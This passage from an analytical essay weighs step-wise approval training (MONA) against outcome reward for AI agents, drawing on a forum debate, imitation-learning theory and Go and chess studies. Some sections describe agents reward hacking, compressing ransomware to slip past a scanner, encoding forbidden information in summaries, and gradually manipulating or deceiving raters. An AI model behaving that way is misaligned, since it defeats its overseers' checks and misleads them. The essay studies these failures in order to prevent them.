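In another of Ngo's examples, an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to include propaganda in favour of AI. To judge the first paragraph, the supervisor predicts the rest of the book, including the propaganda, and is persuaded by it to give the paragraph a higher score. Vaguer predictions would protect the supervisor, but Ngo thinks they would also make the supervisor useless for detailed work. A supervisor who can't predict which nuts and bolts a rocket will need can't approve of making them months in advance. He thinks predictions are unlikely to be precise enough for rockets but too vague for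 propaganda, because engineering generally depends more on exact details than persuasion does.

This version of the dilemma is harder to dismiss because it doesn't assume perfect foresight. But it does assume that the supervisor has to work out the whole plan alone. An agent could instead hand over the rocket's drawings, and the supervisor could check that the bolts fit. Farquhar and colleagues allow such explanations, though they note that doing so may make single-step hacking more likely.

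### Why errors in approval might do less damage

Shah's main defence was that a small error in a reward function can encourage catastrophic behaviour, whereas a small error in approval is unlikely to.

The two-move game with the scoring bug shows why this might be true. An agent in the sacrificed position will learn to play Hidden under either kind of training, because the false 9 arrives immediately. But only full-horizon training also teaches it to play Sacrifice to get there. In a longer game, full-horizon training would teach the agent to spend hundreds of moves reaching the bug.

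Ngo accepted this difference for agents that can tamper with their own reward signal. He expected it to matter little in practice, because an agent exploring at random is very unlikely to find a way to alter its training code. An agent that did alter the code would already have been trying to, and preventing that intention is a separate problem.

Abram Demski pointed out that a step-wise berry agent gets no approval for building something that will later help it fool its judge, while a full-horizon agent seeking the same judge's approval could expect a large return from building it. Alex Turner argued that a dangerous plan would need many separate approvals. Ngo replied that the approvals aren't independent, because one supervisor gives them all by asking where each action leads. If the supervisor wrongly thinks some distant situation would be wonderful, every step towards it looks good.

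Ngo is right that a systematic mistake can support a long harmful plan, though the mistake has to make each step look good in advance. With outcome reward, the agent only has to find some route to a mistaken score. This is a real advantage for approval, but it is little evidence of how well the agent does its job. Small rating errors can still add up over a long episode until the agent is useless at its task, though that is a safer failure than a successful hack.

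Shah also argued that approval has already solved credit assignment. The ratings are fixed, so the agent can learn them by supervised learning, which means learning to reproduce given answers. An agent learning values from rewards has to fit estimates that keep changing as it improves.

### What each side conceded

Shah agreed that having to give approval instead of rewards would be a significant handicap if people could specify rewards correctly. He also agreed that perfect approval could be converted into perfect reward, at least when there are few possible actions. He gave up the idea that step-wise training makes agents think short-sightedly, and said he had never regarded this as one of its major benefits.

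Ngo conceded that after a simple conversion from approval to reward, step-wise training would still do better, because the full-horizon agent would have to redo the credit assignment. He said he would view step-wise training more favorably if long-term credit assignment proved to be a major bottleneck. He also granted that step-wise training forces supervisors to keep watching the agent, though he doubted that anybody would pay for that.

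They roughly agreed that their remaining disagreement was over whether people can give useful approval without estimating consequences. Shah thought people often can. For example, most people reject killing one person to save five with the organs, and he doubted that they do so by forecasting results. He accepted that a supervisor training a more intelligent agent would probably have to focus on consequences, but he expected supervisors, with help from other AI systems, to be more intelligent than their agents.

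The MONA paper contains a better answer to Ngo's point about equal ability to notice. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that is trained to make money using a computer and discovers ransomware. A scanner catches the malicious code in its outgoing messages, and the developers penalise the agent. Under ordinary RL, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it, because the ransomware still makes money. Under MONA, it has no reason to learn this, since compressing the code doesn't look more useful to the rater, even one who has never thought about compression as a threat. Step approval therefore leaves the trick unrewarded if the supervisor simply sees no point in it, whereas outcome reward requires the supervisor to notice the trick and punish it.

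This protection disappears if the rater becomes too good at predicting the recorded outcome. In another of Farquhar and colleagues' tasks, a model summarises a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decides on the loan from the summary alone. Using nationality would raise the recorded reward, but the designers don't want it used. Farquhar and colleagues warn that if the rater consulted a prediction market, where traders bet on the result, the traders might spot nationality hidden in a summary's wording and correctly predict a high reward, without mentioning that the designers would object. The rater would then approve the summary and reinforce the hack without understanding it.

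### Harm that the theorem leaves open

The theorem implies that the agent has an incentive to control its approval, including by persuading the rater within a single step. Byrnes expects explanations written for the rater to become gradually more elaborate, then manipulative, and finally false wherever the rater can't check them. But he tends to accept Karnofsky's view that making proposals look better than they are isn't the kind of habit that leads to an AI escaping human control.

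He is more worried about goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns a goal that matched its training scores but leads to different behaviour in new situations. The rater's opinion depends partly on what will happen, so an agent that wants a high score on its next step benefits from forming expectations about the future. Because those expectations correlate with the score, training may turn some of them into desires about the future. Training reinforces such desires while they help, and would discourage them only if they lowered the next score. If they first conflict with the score when a capable agent is far outside its training conditions, the correction may come too late. Joe Carlsmith, in a report on whether AIs might fake good behaviour during training, also thinks that short episodes designed to produce long-term planning make goals extending beyond the episode more likely. Karnofsky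 considers this danger noticeably less likely than reinforcing the pursuit of unintended outcomes. Theorem 3.1 doesn't help settle this, because it concerns what training rewards and not what the agent comes to want.

A harmful path may also look good at every step. Farquhar and colleagues can't prove that step-wise training rules out any class of hacks, and they use a small example to show why general claims fail. An agent that considers only the next reward takes the path with the best total, 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead takes one that ends at −91. A longer horizon usually finds more reward, but not always, and a short-sighted agent can also reach a hack if the steps that set it up happen to score well. They consider this much less dangerous than optimising to find the hack. That seems right, since real hacks that fool people for a long time are presumably rare and hard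 to reach by accident.

### Where the gain and the cost come from

Step approval removes no hacks when the rater and the outcome reward favour the same actions. Any safety gain from removing hacks, and any loss of capability, must come from situations where the two disagree.

In the two-move game, a step-wise agent whose rater sees no merit in Hidden gets 6, while an agent trained on outcomes goes for the recorded 9. If the 9 is real, the rater's ignorance has cost 3 points. If it comes from a bug, and playing Hidden is really worth −20 to the people running the game, the same ignorance has saved them 26. With a probability *q* that the 9 is false, the outcome-trained agent's expected real value is

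$$9(1-q) - 20q = 9 - 29q$$

This is less than 6 once *q* exceeds 3/29, or about 10%. If a false 9 did less harm, the threshold would be higher.

Farquhar and colleagues describe the choice similarly. Their method prevents agents from learning strategies that people can't understand, whether harmful or excellent. In 2025, they didn't recommend it for existing systems, because those could do only limited harm.

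Disagreement between the two signals isn't valuable in itself, because a rater may dislike a harmless and effective move, or approve a harmful one after a persuasive explanation. If developers could tell from a finished game whether the 9 was real, they wouldn't need step approval. They could correct the score and continue to train on outcomes. The case for giving up outcome reward is strongest when people can't tell a brilliant plan from a successful hack even after seeing the results.

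## How far above its rater can a step-rated agent get?

How much capability an agent loses by training without outcomes depends on its competence ceiling, the best performance a training signal can produce given what the rater can recognise as good. That ceiling could be set by what the rater can do, by what the rater can recognise as good when the agent does it, or by what the rater can recognise as good once the agent has explained it.

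The two-move game shows how these differ. Suppose the rater opens with Plain and would follow Sacrifice with Obvious. An agent that copies this rater gets 6 from the start, or 2 if a game begins from the sacrificed position. Suppose also that the rater would never think of Hidden but recognizes it as good once the agent plays it. An agent that trains on this rater's scores gets 9 from the sacrificed position, but still only 6 from the start, because the rater scores Sacrifice before seeing Hidden. If the agent says when it plays Sacrifice that it will play Hidden next, the rater can check both moves and give Sacrifice a 9.

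| What the agent learns from | Result from the start | Result from the sacrificed position |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the rater's moves | 6 | 2 |
| Scores from a rater who recognises Hidden when it appears | 6 | 9 |
| Scores from a rater who also checks the agent's explanations | 9 | 9 |

Explanations help only if the rater can tell true ones from false ones. If the agent wrote in its note that Sacrifice followed by Obvious earns 12 points, and the rater believed it, training would teach the agent to choose a sequence that actually earns 2, less than it would get by copying the rater.

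### When is judging easier than doing?

Anyone who can check a solution can also find one by proposing candidates and testing each. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) uses this to argue that the gap between judging and generating is the time it takes to search. For example, a plan made of twenty yes-or-no choices has about a million versions. A rater who needs one second to check a complete plan could find a good one alone, but it might take 12 days. An agent that proposes a good plan immediately saves the rater that search.

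*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) calls this the computational gap and distinguishes it from the aesthetic gap, between recognising great prose and writing it, and the factual gap, between picking a name from a list and remembering it unprompted. Davidson and colleagues studied the factual gap by teaching eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to confirm these facts before they could produce them, and at some stages confirmed them well above chance but almost never produced them. With enough training, the gap usually closed. After further training on a new answer to the same question, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one. A rater with this kind of knowledge can recognise more than it can recall, but it also approves some outdated steps.

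*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) offers a way to measure such gaps. It compares the average quality of a model's answers, as a baseline, with the quality of the answer that a second model picks as the best of several and the quality of the answer that receives the least severe written criticism.

Judging is not always much easier than solving, however. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 open models and GPT-4o as both solvers and judges on problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The judges were less likely to accept a correct answer when the problem was hard, and they were worse at detecting a strong solver's mistakes than a weak solver's. On problems of medium difficulty, a model's ability to judge rose roughly in line with its ability to solve. These models are all old now, and they judged complete answers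 instead of steps in a long task. But if the pattern holds for step ratings, the rater's advantage will be smallest on hard tasks with a strong agent, which is where it matters most.

Judging an early step can also require search. The rater can judge Hidden by looking at what it achieves, but to judge Sacrifice it must first find Hidden, which is the kind of search that judging was supposed to avoid. The agent can do this search and report the result, but even a good explanation may be long, because a plan against an opponent must have an answer to every reply. With three plausible replies at each of ten turns, there are 59,049 lines to check.

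### One round of policy improvement

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent can do at least as well as an imperfect rater. Let μ be the rater's own policy, and let the approval for a step be the value of the next state if the rater played on from there. Adding the immediate reward gives *Q*<sup>μ</sup>(*s*, *a*), the total to expect if the agent takes action *a* and the rater does everything after that. The trained agent π picks the action with the highest such score in every state. The rater's own action is one of the options, so

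$$V^{\mu}(s) \;\le\; Q^{\mu}(s, \pi(s)) \;=\; r^{I}(s, \pi(s)) + \mathbb{E}\left[V^{\mu}(s')\right]$$

This inequality means that letting the agent take one step before the rater takes over is at least as good as letting the rater play throughout. The same inequality applies in the next state *s′*, so letting the agent take two steps is at least as good as letting it take one. We can repeat this argument until the agent plays every step of the episode. The expected total never falls along the way, so *V*<sup>π</sup>(*s*) ≥ *V*<sup>μ</sup>(*s*) in every state.

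This is the policy improvement theorem, a standard result in reinforcement learning. Farquhar and colleagues describe MONA as a "1-step improvement" over the rater and imitation as a "0-step" improvement.

One round can still produce a large gain. By the performance difference lemma, the gain equals the sum of the agent's advantages over the rater along the path the agent takes, and none of those advantages is negative. If each of the agent's 50 steps is worth 0.01 more than the rater's choice, the agent finishes 0.5 ahead, which is half the scale when rewards run from 0 to 1.

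In the two-move game, one round teaches the agent Hidden, but it still opens with Plain. The agent can improve further only if the rater revalues the sacrificed position from 2 to 9 to reflect the agent's improved play. A second round then teaches it Sacrifice.

Alternating between revaluing positions and improving the policy is called policy iteration. Each round makes play optimal at least one step further back from the end, so an episode of *H* steps needs at most *H* rounds, provided the agent can choose separately in each state. Ordinary RL does roughly this throughout training, because its value estimates follow the agent's latest play. A step-rated agent gets a new round only when the rater's opinion changes. The rater might work out by reasoning alone that Hidden is strong, or might learn it by watching the agent's games, in which case outcomes influence training again through the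 rater. Watching may not help much, though, because the rater rarely sees what an agent that opens with Plain would do after Sacrifice.

### Who takes the remaining steps?

The theorem covers ratings that assume the rater will finish the task. The ceiling is higher with accurate ratings that assume the agent will finish it. As the agent learns Hidden in the two-move game, the rating for Sacrifice then rises and eventually overtakes Plain's, as it does under outcome reward. The agent's progress improves the next ratings, so the agent gets many rounds of improvement instead of one.

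But to give these ratings accurately, the rater has to know both what Hidden achieves and how often the agent plays it. A rater who can't see Hidden might still trust the agent's record and assume it will find something good. That would raise the ceiling on the agent's performance but weaken the safety argument. Farquhar and colleagues consider these ratings fairly safe because the rater approves a step only after seeing why it helps, and a rater who relies on the agent's record hasn't seen that.

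Assuming that the rater will continue causes a different problem when the rater is more skilled than the agent. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) gives the example of two roads to the same goal. The short one is narrow, with cliffs on both sides, and the long one is safe. The expert can drive the short road quickly, so ratings based on the expert's driving favour it. The learner can't steer that precisely, so it takes the short road and eventually falls off, even though it could have managed the long one. Ratings that allowed for the learner's imprecise steering would have favoured the long road. The example doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that the agent can take the highest-rated action in every state.

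### Learning from a fallible teacher

The cliff road example comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns from an expert's behaviour. Simple methods count every disagreement with the expert as equally bad. Ross and Bagnell note that a learner trained this way might drive straight off the cliff, because it can easily match the expert's steering once the car is falling.

The AggreVaTe algorithm accounts for how serious each mistake is. The learner drives until a randomly chosen moment and tries some action, and then the expert takes over and finishes the trip. The total penalty for the rest of the trip becomes the score for that action. After many trips, the learner trains to choose actions with low scores, and the process repeats with the improved learner driving. Because the learner drives first, it collects scores in the situations its own mistakes lead to, which an expert would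 rarely get into.

Ross and Bagnell prove that, with enough rounds and data, the learner's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most *T*ε<sub>class</sub>. Here *T* is the number of steps, and ε<sub>class</sub> is the average extra cost per step, judged by the expert's scores, of the best policy the learner can represent compared with always taking the best-scored action. *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (2018) measures this extra cost against the expert's own actions instead. It can then be negative, which means the learner beats the expert. The same paper describes AggreVaTe as approximately one step of policy iteration starting from the expert. The number of rounds doesn't change this basic limit, because every round uses the same expert's continuation.

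*Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher* (Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2015) shows how restrictive this can be. It calls a policy locally optimal if no change to a single decision improves it. If a weak teacher always finishes the episode, a learner can fit the teacher's scores perfectly and still be one decision away from an arbitrarily large gain. Similarly, in the two-move game, an agent that opens with Plain but knows Hidden could score 9 instead of 6 by changing only its first move. If Hidden were worth 1,000, the teacher's scores for the first move would still be 6 and 2.

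In Chang and colleagues' algorithm, LOLS, the teacher finishes with probability β and the learner with probability 1 − β. They prove an upper limit on a weighted sum of how far the learner falls short of the teacher (weight β) and how much it could gain by changing single decisions (weight 1 − β). When the limit is small, the learner is either about as good as the teacher and close to locally optimal, or much better than the teacher.

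The limit isn't always small, though. If β is one half and the learner has mastered Hidden, Sacrifice averages (2 + 9)/2 = 5.5, which is below 6, so the learner keeps opening with Plain. It switches only if the teacher finishes fewer than three games in seven. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed mixture can leave such a gap however much data the learner sees. They also prove that changing one decision at a time can take exponentially many updates to reach even a local optimum. Their proof uses policies that must take the same action at a given step whatever happened earlier, so it doesn't conflict with the *H*-round limit for policy iteration.

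In one of their experiments, a program learned to work out the grammatical structure of sentences. The table gives the percentage of words it attached to the correct parent word. The learner made the early decisions in every case.

| Teacher | Teacher finishes | Either finishes, with equal probability | Learner finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 90.7 | 90.5 | 86.9 |
| Suboptimal | 87.1 | 90.2 | 86.8 |
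| Bad (picks any legal action) | 75.8 | 89.4 | 87.5 |

The bottom left figure shows how much one round can achieve. Scores based on a teacher that picks arbitrary actions produced a learner that got three quarters of the words right. Having the learner instead of the teacher finish half of the attempts raised this to 89.4%, almost as good as learning from an optimal teacher. In another task, classifying computer network traffic, the bad teacher did no measurable harm.

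These results are less encouraging for step approval than they look, because the program learned from outcomes in every column. It completed the sentence, compared the result with the correct answer and used the difference as the score. It surpassed the bad teacher by observing what its own choices led to, which a rater using foresight would have to predict.

*Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM* (2023) adapts this family of methods to language models. It replaces the mixture with a switch from the teacher's continuations to a form of ordinary RL after a set number of training rounds. In the two-move game, the switch would solve the problem with the 5.5, since the learner's own continuation gives Sacrifice its full 9.

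### How rating errors add up

A rater might try to estimate the optimal Q-values directly, rather than describe anyone's actual play. The earlier bound then applies, so if every rating is within ε of the true value, the agent loses at most 2*H*ε over an episode of *H* steps. With 50 steps and ratings accurate to within 0.01, the bound is 1, the full range of a reward that runs from 0 to 1.

An agent can lose this much. Suppose each of the 50 steps offers a right action with a reward of 0.02 and a wrong one with no reward. A rater who underrates every right action by 0.01 and overrates every wrong one by the same amount gives them equal scores. An agent that breaks every tie by choosing the wrong action ends with a total reward of 0 instead of 1.

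Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, prove the equivalent result for tasks that never end and use a discount factor γ. If the Q-values are off by at most ε, the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). If the state values are off by at most ε, the loss is at most 2γε/(1 − γ). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calculates that in the second case, the loss can be 198 times the error when γ = 0.99. Singh and Yee add that a policy with a small loss in total reward can still fail at its task, because with heavy discounting, a policy that never reaches a distant goal can have almost the same value as one that does.

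Agents often do much better than these bounds because errors in the ratings do no harm if the best action still ranks first. *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* (Farahmand, 2011) considers states with two actions and calls the difference between their optimal values the action gap. If the error in each rating is less than half the gap, the agent chooses correctly, and more accurate ratings would not improve its choice. If the gap is tiny, the agent may choose wrongly, but it loses very little.

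Farahmand shows that when close calls are rare, the loss shrinks faster than the rating error. In a simulated walk along a chain of 500 states, the loss was roughly proportional to the error raised to the power of 1.85, so a tenfold reduction in the error reduced the loss about 70-fold.

The gap also depends on whether the agent can undo a mistake. If a web agent opens the wrong page and the rater then approves going back, the agent has wasted two clicks. But if it sends a confidential file to the wrong person, it can't undo that, and the whole task could fail.

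In the two-move game, the openings differ in value by 3, so a rater could misjudge both by almost 1.5 and still rank them correctly. The rater who values Sacrifice at 2 is wrong by 7. The average error over the whole game could still be small if most other ratings were accurate. A rater can therefore be right about nearly every step and still set a low ceiling on the agent's performance, if the few mistakes fall on crucial decisions. For example, top players at first took Move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo for a blunder.

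### Looking slightly further ahead

If the rater's foresight is too short, developers could let training pass rewards back over a few steps. In the two-move game, a horizon of two steps is enough to find the 9, because the real reward for Hidden then counts towards Sacrifice. But a slightly longer horizon can also do harm, as in the example from Farquhar and colleagues with totals of 91 and −91. The following rewards would produce those totals:

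| Path | First reward | Second reward | Third reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 1 | −10 | 100 | 91 |
| Lower | 0 | 10 | −101 | −91 |

An agent that considers only the first reward prefers the upper path, 1 to 0. An agent that considers the first two prefers the lower path, 10 to −9, and an agent that considers all three prefers the upper path again. The two-step agent sees the temporary setback on the upper path but not the reward that follows it.

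These agents receive no approval. A rater who could accurately value the position after two steps would add 100 to the upper path and −101 to the lower one, and the two-step agent would choose correctly. With a longer horizon, the rater therefore still has to predict, but from a later point, unless the horizon reaches the end of the episode, and a horizon that stops at a bad moment can be worse than none.

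### Doing better than the rater without seeing further

An agent can also surpass its rater without deeper foresight, most simply by being faster. The trained agent may take a second to reproduce a judgment that took the rater an hour during training. If the rater decides better with more time, the agent will outperform the rater when a deadline forces quick decisions. The agent can also work on thousands of such tasks at once.

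Consistency matters more as episodes get longer. A rater who chooses correctly 90% of the time gets through 50 steps without a mistake only about once in 200 attempts. If those mistakes come from tiredness or distraction, they differ from one occasion to the next, and an agent that trains on many ratings of similar situations learns the average judgment. It can then make the right choice nearly every time. Training doesn't remove the rater's consistent errors, such as always undervaluing sacrifices.

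The agent can also combine knowledge from several raters. A chemist could rate the chemical steps of a project, a lawyer the contracts and an engineer the factory design, and one agent could learn from all three. It might then complete a project that none of them could manage alone. However, somebody still has to recognise steps whose value depends on more than one speciality, such as a chemical process that is slower but avoids a patent.

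Finally, the agent can consider many more candidate steps than a person would think of. Suppose one candidate in a hundred is excellent. A batch of 100 then contains at least one excellent candidate about 63% of the time. If the rater accepts every excellent candidate and wrongly accepts 5% of the others, a typical batch yields one excellent step and about five bad ones. Selection has raised the share of excellent steps from 1% to about 17%, which is a large improvement but far from reliable. Most of the accepted steps are still the rater's mistakes, and adding candidates doesn't change that proportion.

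Zhou and colleagues measured a similar effect by sampling 64 answers to each problem and keeping only those that a judge accepted. With the same judge, Gemma2-9B closed about three quarters of the gap to Gemma2-27B, a model three times its size. But even a strong judge added little when the model producing the answers was already strong.

In the two-move game, none of these advantages changes the opening. A rater who consistently values the position after Sacrifice at 2 will reject that move however quickly or often the agent proposes it.

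## What do experts' misjudgments in Go and chess show?

In professional Go and chess, strong players undervalue some moves that programs trained on outcomes play successfully. These moves are real counterparts of Sacrifice. Both games have long records of expert decisions and programs strong enough to check those decisions, so researchers can measure how far human foresight falls short.

### Move 37

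In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a five-game match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. One of AlphaGo's neural networks imitated human experts' moves, a second improved on the first by learning from the results of games against itself, and a third predicted the winner from a given position. The program chose its moves by searching through possible continuations with the help of such networks.

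On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge. A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing stone to press it towards the edge. On the fifth line, it usually lets the opponent take too much territory underneath. Metz (2016), in *The Sadness and Beauty of Watching Google's AI Play Go*, adds that AlphaGo was abandoning a group of stones in the lower half of the board and that Lee spent nearly 15 minutes on his reply.

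Some professionals did not think the move was a blunder. *Our creative, beautiful, unpredictable machines* quotes Michael Redmond, who was commentating, calling it "a creative move". Fan Hui, the European champion who had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo and then advised its developers, was unsure what to think at first, but said that after about ten seconds he saw how it connected with the earlier moves. In a later statement for Google Arts & Culture, Fan said the move went against all conventional teaching and that no experienced human player would ever have played it. Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000.

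That number estimates how often people would choose the move, not how they would rate it once they saw it. Google gave the same 1 in 10,000 estimate for a move that a human did play, Lee's move 78 in the fourth game. According to Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), commentators called that move brilliant, and AlphaGo then made a mistake and lost the game.

It is harder to say when the worth of Move 37 became clear. Kierulf praised it on the day of the game in *AlphaGo Don't Care* (2016). A day later, *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* (2016) argued that the move hadn't won the game by itself, because an expert commentary had Lee ahead for several stretches afterwards, before he ran short of time and lost on move 211. But Lee said he never felt that he was leading, according to American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016). Three years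 later, AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) analysed the game with KataGo, a newer superhuman program, which would have made one exchange first and then played the same move.

So the result of the game settled very little about the move.

### What a rater would have scored

A professional scoring AlphaGo's moves as it made them, and judging quickly by conventional teaching, would have rated Move 37 below the ordinary alternatives. Step-wise training on that score would have made an already rare move less likely. A rater who took ten seconds, as Fan did, or who saw the continuation AlphaGo expected, might have scored it much higher. But Move 37 would have to score higher than every other move in that position, and calling it creative doesn't establish that it would.

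Move 15 of the same game is a harder case. It was a peep, which threatens to cut between two enemy stones. Kierulf notes that players usually make this one much later, and never without first extending along the bottom. AlphaGo added another stone at move 29, and Move 37 then made the earlier moves work, leaving it with ten points of territory there. To approve of move 15 for that reason, a rater would have needed to see 22 moves ahead. AlphaGo may not have seen that far either. Training on outcomes can teach a program that positions of a certain kind tend to win, even if it can't identify the winning continuation.

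The agent also has to play the move before the rater can score it. An agent that starts out imitating people would play Move 37 about once in 10,000 visits to that position, and positions so far into a game hardly ever recur. Outcome-based training has the same problem, which AlphaGo overcame with search.

### Learning without human examples

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a program that started from random play and learned only from games against itself. *AlphaGo*, an online archive of the games, records that after three days and 4.9 million games it beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. After 40 days and 29 million games of training, a larger version beat the much stronger AlphaGo Master 89–11.

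Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design as the self-taught program to predict human experts' moves. It improved faster at first and remained better at predicting what professionals would play, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day of training.

This is strong evidence against copying experts, but weaker evidence against training on their ratings. An agent that trains on a professional's scores can get at least one round of policy improvement beyond the professional's own play, and the human-trained network got none. Still, the agent would have to improve far beyond the professional to match the best programs. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, notes that AlphaGo Zero reached an Elo rating of 5,185, while no human has passed 3,900. Elo predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings,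 so if these two are comparable, the best human player would win about one game in 1,600.

### Seventy-one years of professional moves

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) measured how professional Go players' decisions changed once superhuman programs appeared. They took the first 60 moves of professional games played between 1950 and 2021, more than 5.8 million moves in all, and had KataGo choose its own move in every position. They defined a move's quality as 100% minus the win rate it gave up compared with KataGo's choice. Move quality improved comparatively little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017.

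Shin and colleagues also marked the first move in each game that departed from every earlier game in the database. Before superhuman programs appeared, these novel moves were about 0.61 percentage points worse than other moves. Afterwards, other moves improved by 0.60 points and novel moves by 1.11, which reduced the difference to 0.09.

Professionals seem to have learned to judge positions better, since memorising the programs' moves can't explain all of the improvement. It also appears among the 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, in replies to opponents who had just deviated from KataGo's recommended moves, and after move 20, by which point 99% of games were unique.

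This suggests that human foresight is limited but can be improved. The best players in the world had been making mistakes that lowered their chances of winning. They could learn to avoid these mistakes, but generations of study hadn't taught them how. However, professionals know who won their games, so their record doesn't test foresight alone. It shows what people achieve with foresight and a comparatively small number of outcomes.

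Professional Go players don't always give game results much weight. Beheim describes an eighth move in one opening sequence that had become popular by the early 1990s and had a respectable win rate. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the century, called it poor compared with the alternatives, and professionals soon stopped playing it. Go Seigen may have been right, but the players followed a rater's judgment over the move's results so far.

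News of AlphaGo's victory doesn't seem to have been enough to improve human play. The review *Computers and chess masters* describes a study by Choi and colleagues in which decision quality stayed roughly level until early 2017, when a free program based on the new methods came out. Quality then rose by over half a percentage point within a year and by two points in under two years. Korean players who had no access to such programs during their army service did not improve significantly. Players improved when they could ask a strong program about one position after another, so better human ratings came from a machine that had learned from outcomes.

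Some human judgments needed little correction. Beheim analysed 118,348 games between human players from 1600 to 2024, and found that superhuman programs changed the distribution of opening moves only modestly and briefly. The rate of change peaked in 2018 and then returned to its usual level, and no new families of openings formed. His main measure covers only the first two moves, so his finding doesn't contradict Shin and colleagues. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* cites evidence that human moves had been drifting towards those of an AlphaGo Zero-like program for 300 years before agreement rose steeply after 2017, which suggests that human players were already improving, but very slowly.

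### Teaching AlphaZero's plans to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned chess through self-play, as AlphaGo Zero had learned Go. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could find many human chess concepts in its network, although it was trained without human games. AlphaZero also makes long-term sacrifices, which are less familiar and difficult for a step rater to judge.

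*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes a position in which a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero instead moves the bishop to g5, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. The purpose of this seemingly pointless detour appears four moves later, when White gives up the queen, conventionally worth 9 points, for a knight and a bishop worth 6 together, and continues developing the other pieces. White is better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable, and would be lost if the pawn had not moved there.

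A rater scoring the bishop's first move would have to foresee the sacrifice and judge correctly that White is better despite having less material. Reading AlphaZero's line to the end doesn't prove that White is better, because the line doesn't end in checkmate or win the material back. The rater has to trust an evaluation of the final position.

Schut and colleagues tested whether people could learn such plans. They searched AlphaZero's internal representations for concepts that another network could learn from examples and that AlphaZero's games expressed better than human games did. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

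| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The players improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept. The study had no control group, the second set of puzzles may have been easier, and seeing AlphaZero's play may simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves. The starting score of 25% is also a poor guide to ordinary chess, since the researchers picked positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed.

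The grandmasters' comments are more informative about rating. After seeing the solutions, they called the ideas "clever" and "very nice", but also "not natural". This suggests they could often appreciate a plan they hadn't found. However, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that players had considered some of AlphaZero's moves and rejected them. In those cases, an agent that proposed the right move wouldn't have been enough, because the rater had already undervalued it.

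### Language models and the size of a mistake

For most tasks the rater is now likely to be a language model, and in chess its judgment can be checked against an engine (a chess-playing program). *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) evaluates how eight language models, four of them frontier models, explain engine moves. Their explanations often rely on surface features of the position instead of ideas that carry over to other positions.

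*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) presents QUEEN, a language model whose specialised training helps it outplay general-purpose frontier models by more than 450 rating points. QUEEN is still weaker than the chess engine Leela, which the paper attributes to the difficulty of expressing an expert's latent knowledge in words. This difficulty matters for any scheme in which an agent explains its steps to a rater, because the agent may choose a good move without being able to say why it is good. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found something similar inside a network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encode human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy falls to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers, which drive its superior play.

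People and engines also disagree about mistakes that are far from tiny. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) compares language models' verdicts on chess moves with an engine's. To label each move, it converts the engine's evaluation *c*, in hundredths of a pawn, into a chance of winning:

$$\text{Win\%} = 50 + 50\left(\frac{2}{1 + e^{-0.00368208\,c}} - 1\right)$$

The comparison leaves out the 60 of 325 positions in which the move lost 10 to 20 percentage points, because human annotators routinely disagree with the engine about such moves. From a level position, a loss of that size corresponds to 1.1 to 2.3 pawns.

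The annotators often have sound practical reasons for disagreeing with an engine, whose first choice may not suit a player who can't follow it up precisely. But these disagreements are large, while the improvement that Shin and colleagues measured in Go was only about 0.6 percentage points for an ordinary move. Although win rates from different games and programs aren't directly comparable, a rater would probably need much finer judgment than these annotators show to teach superhuman play.

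### Blunders that people can see

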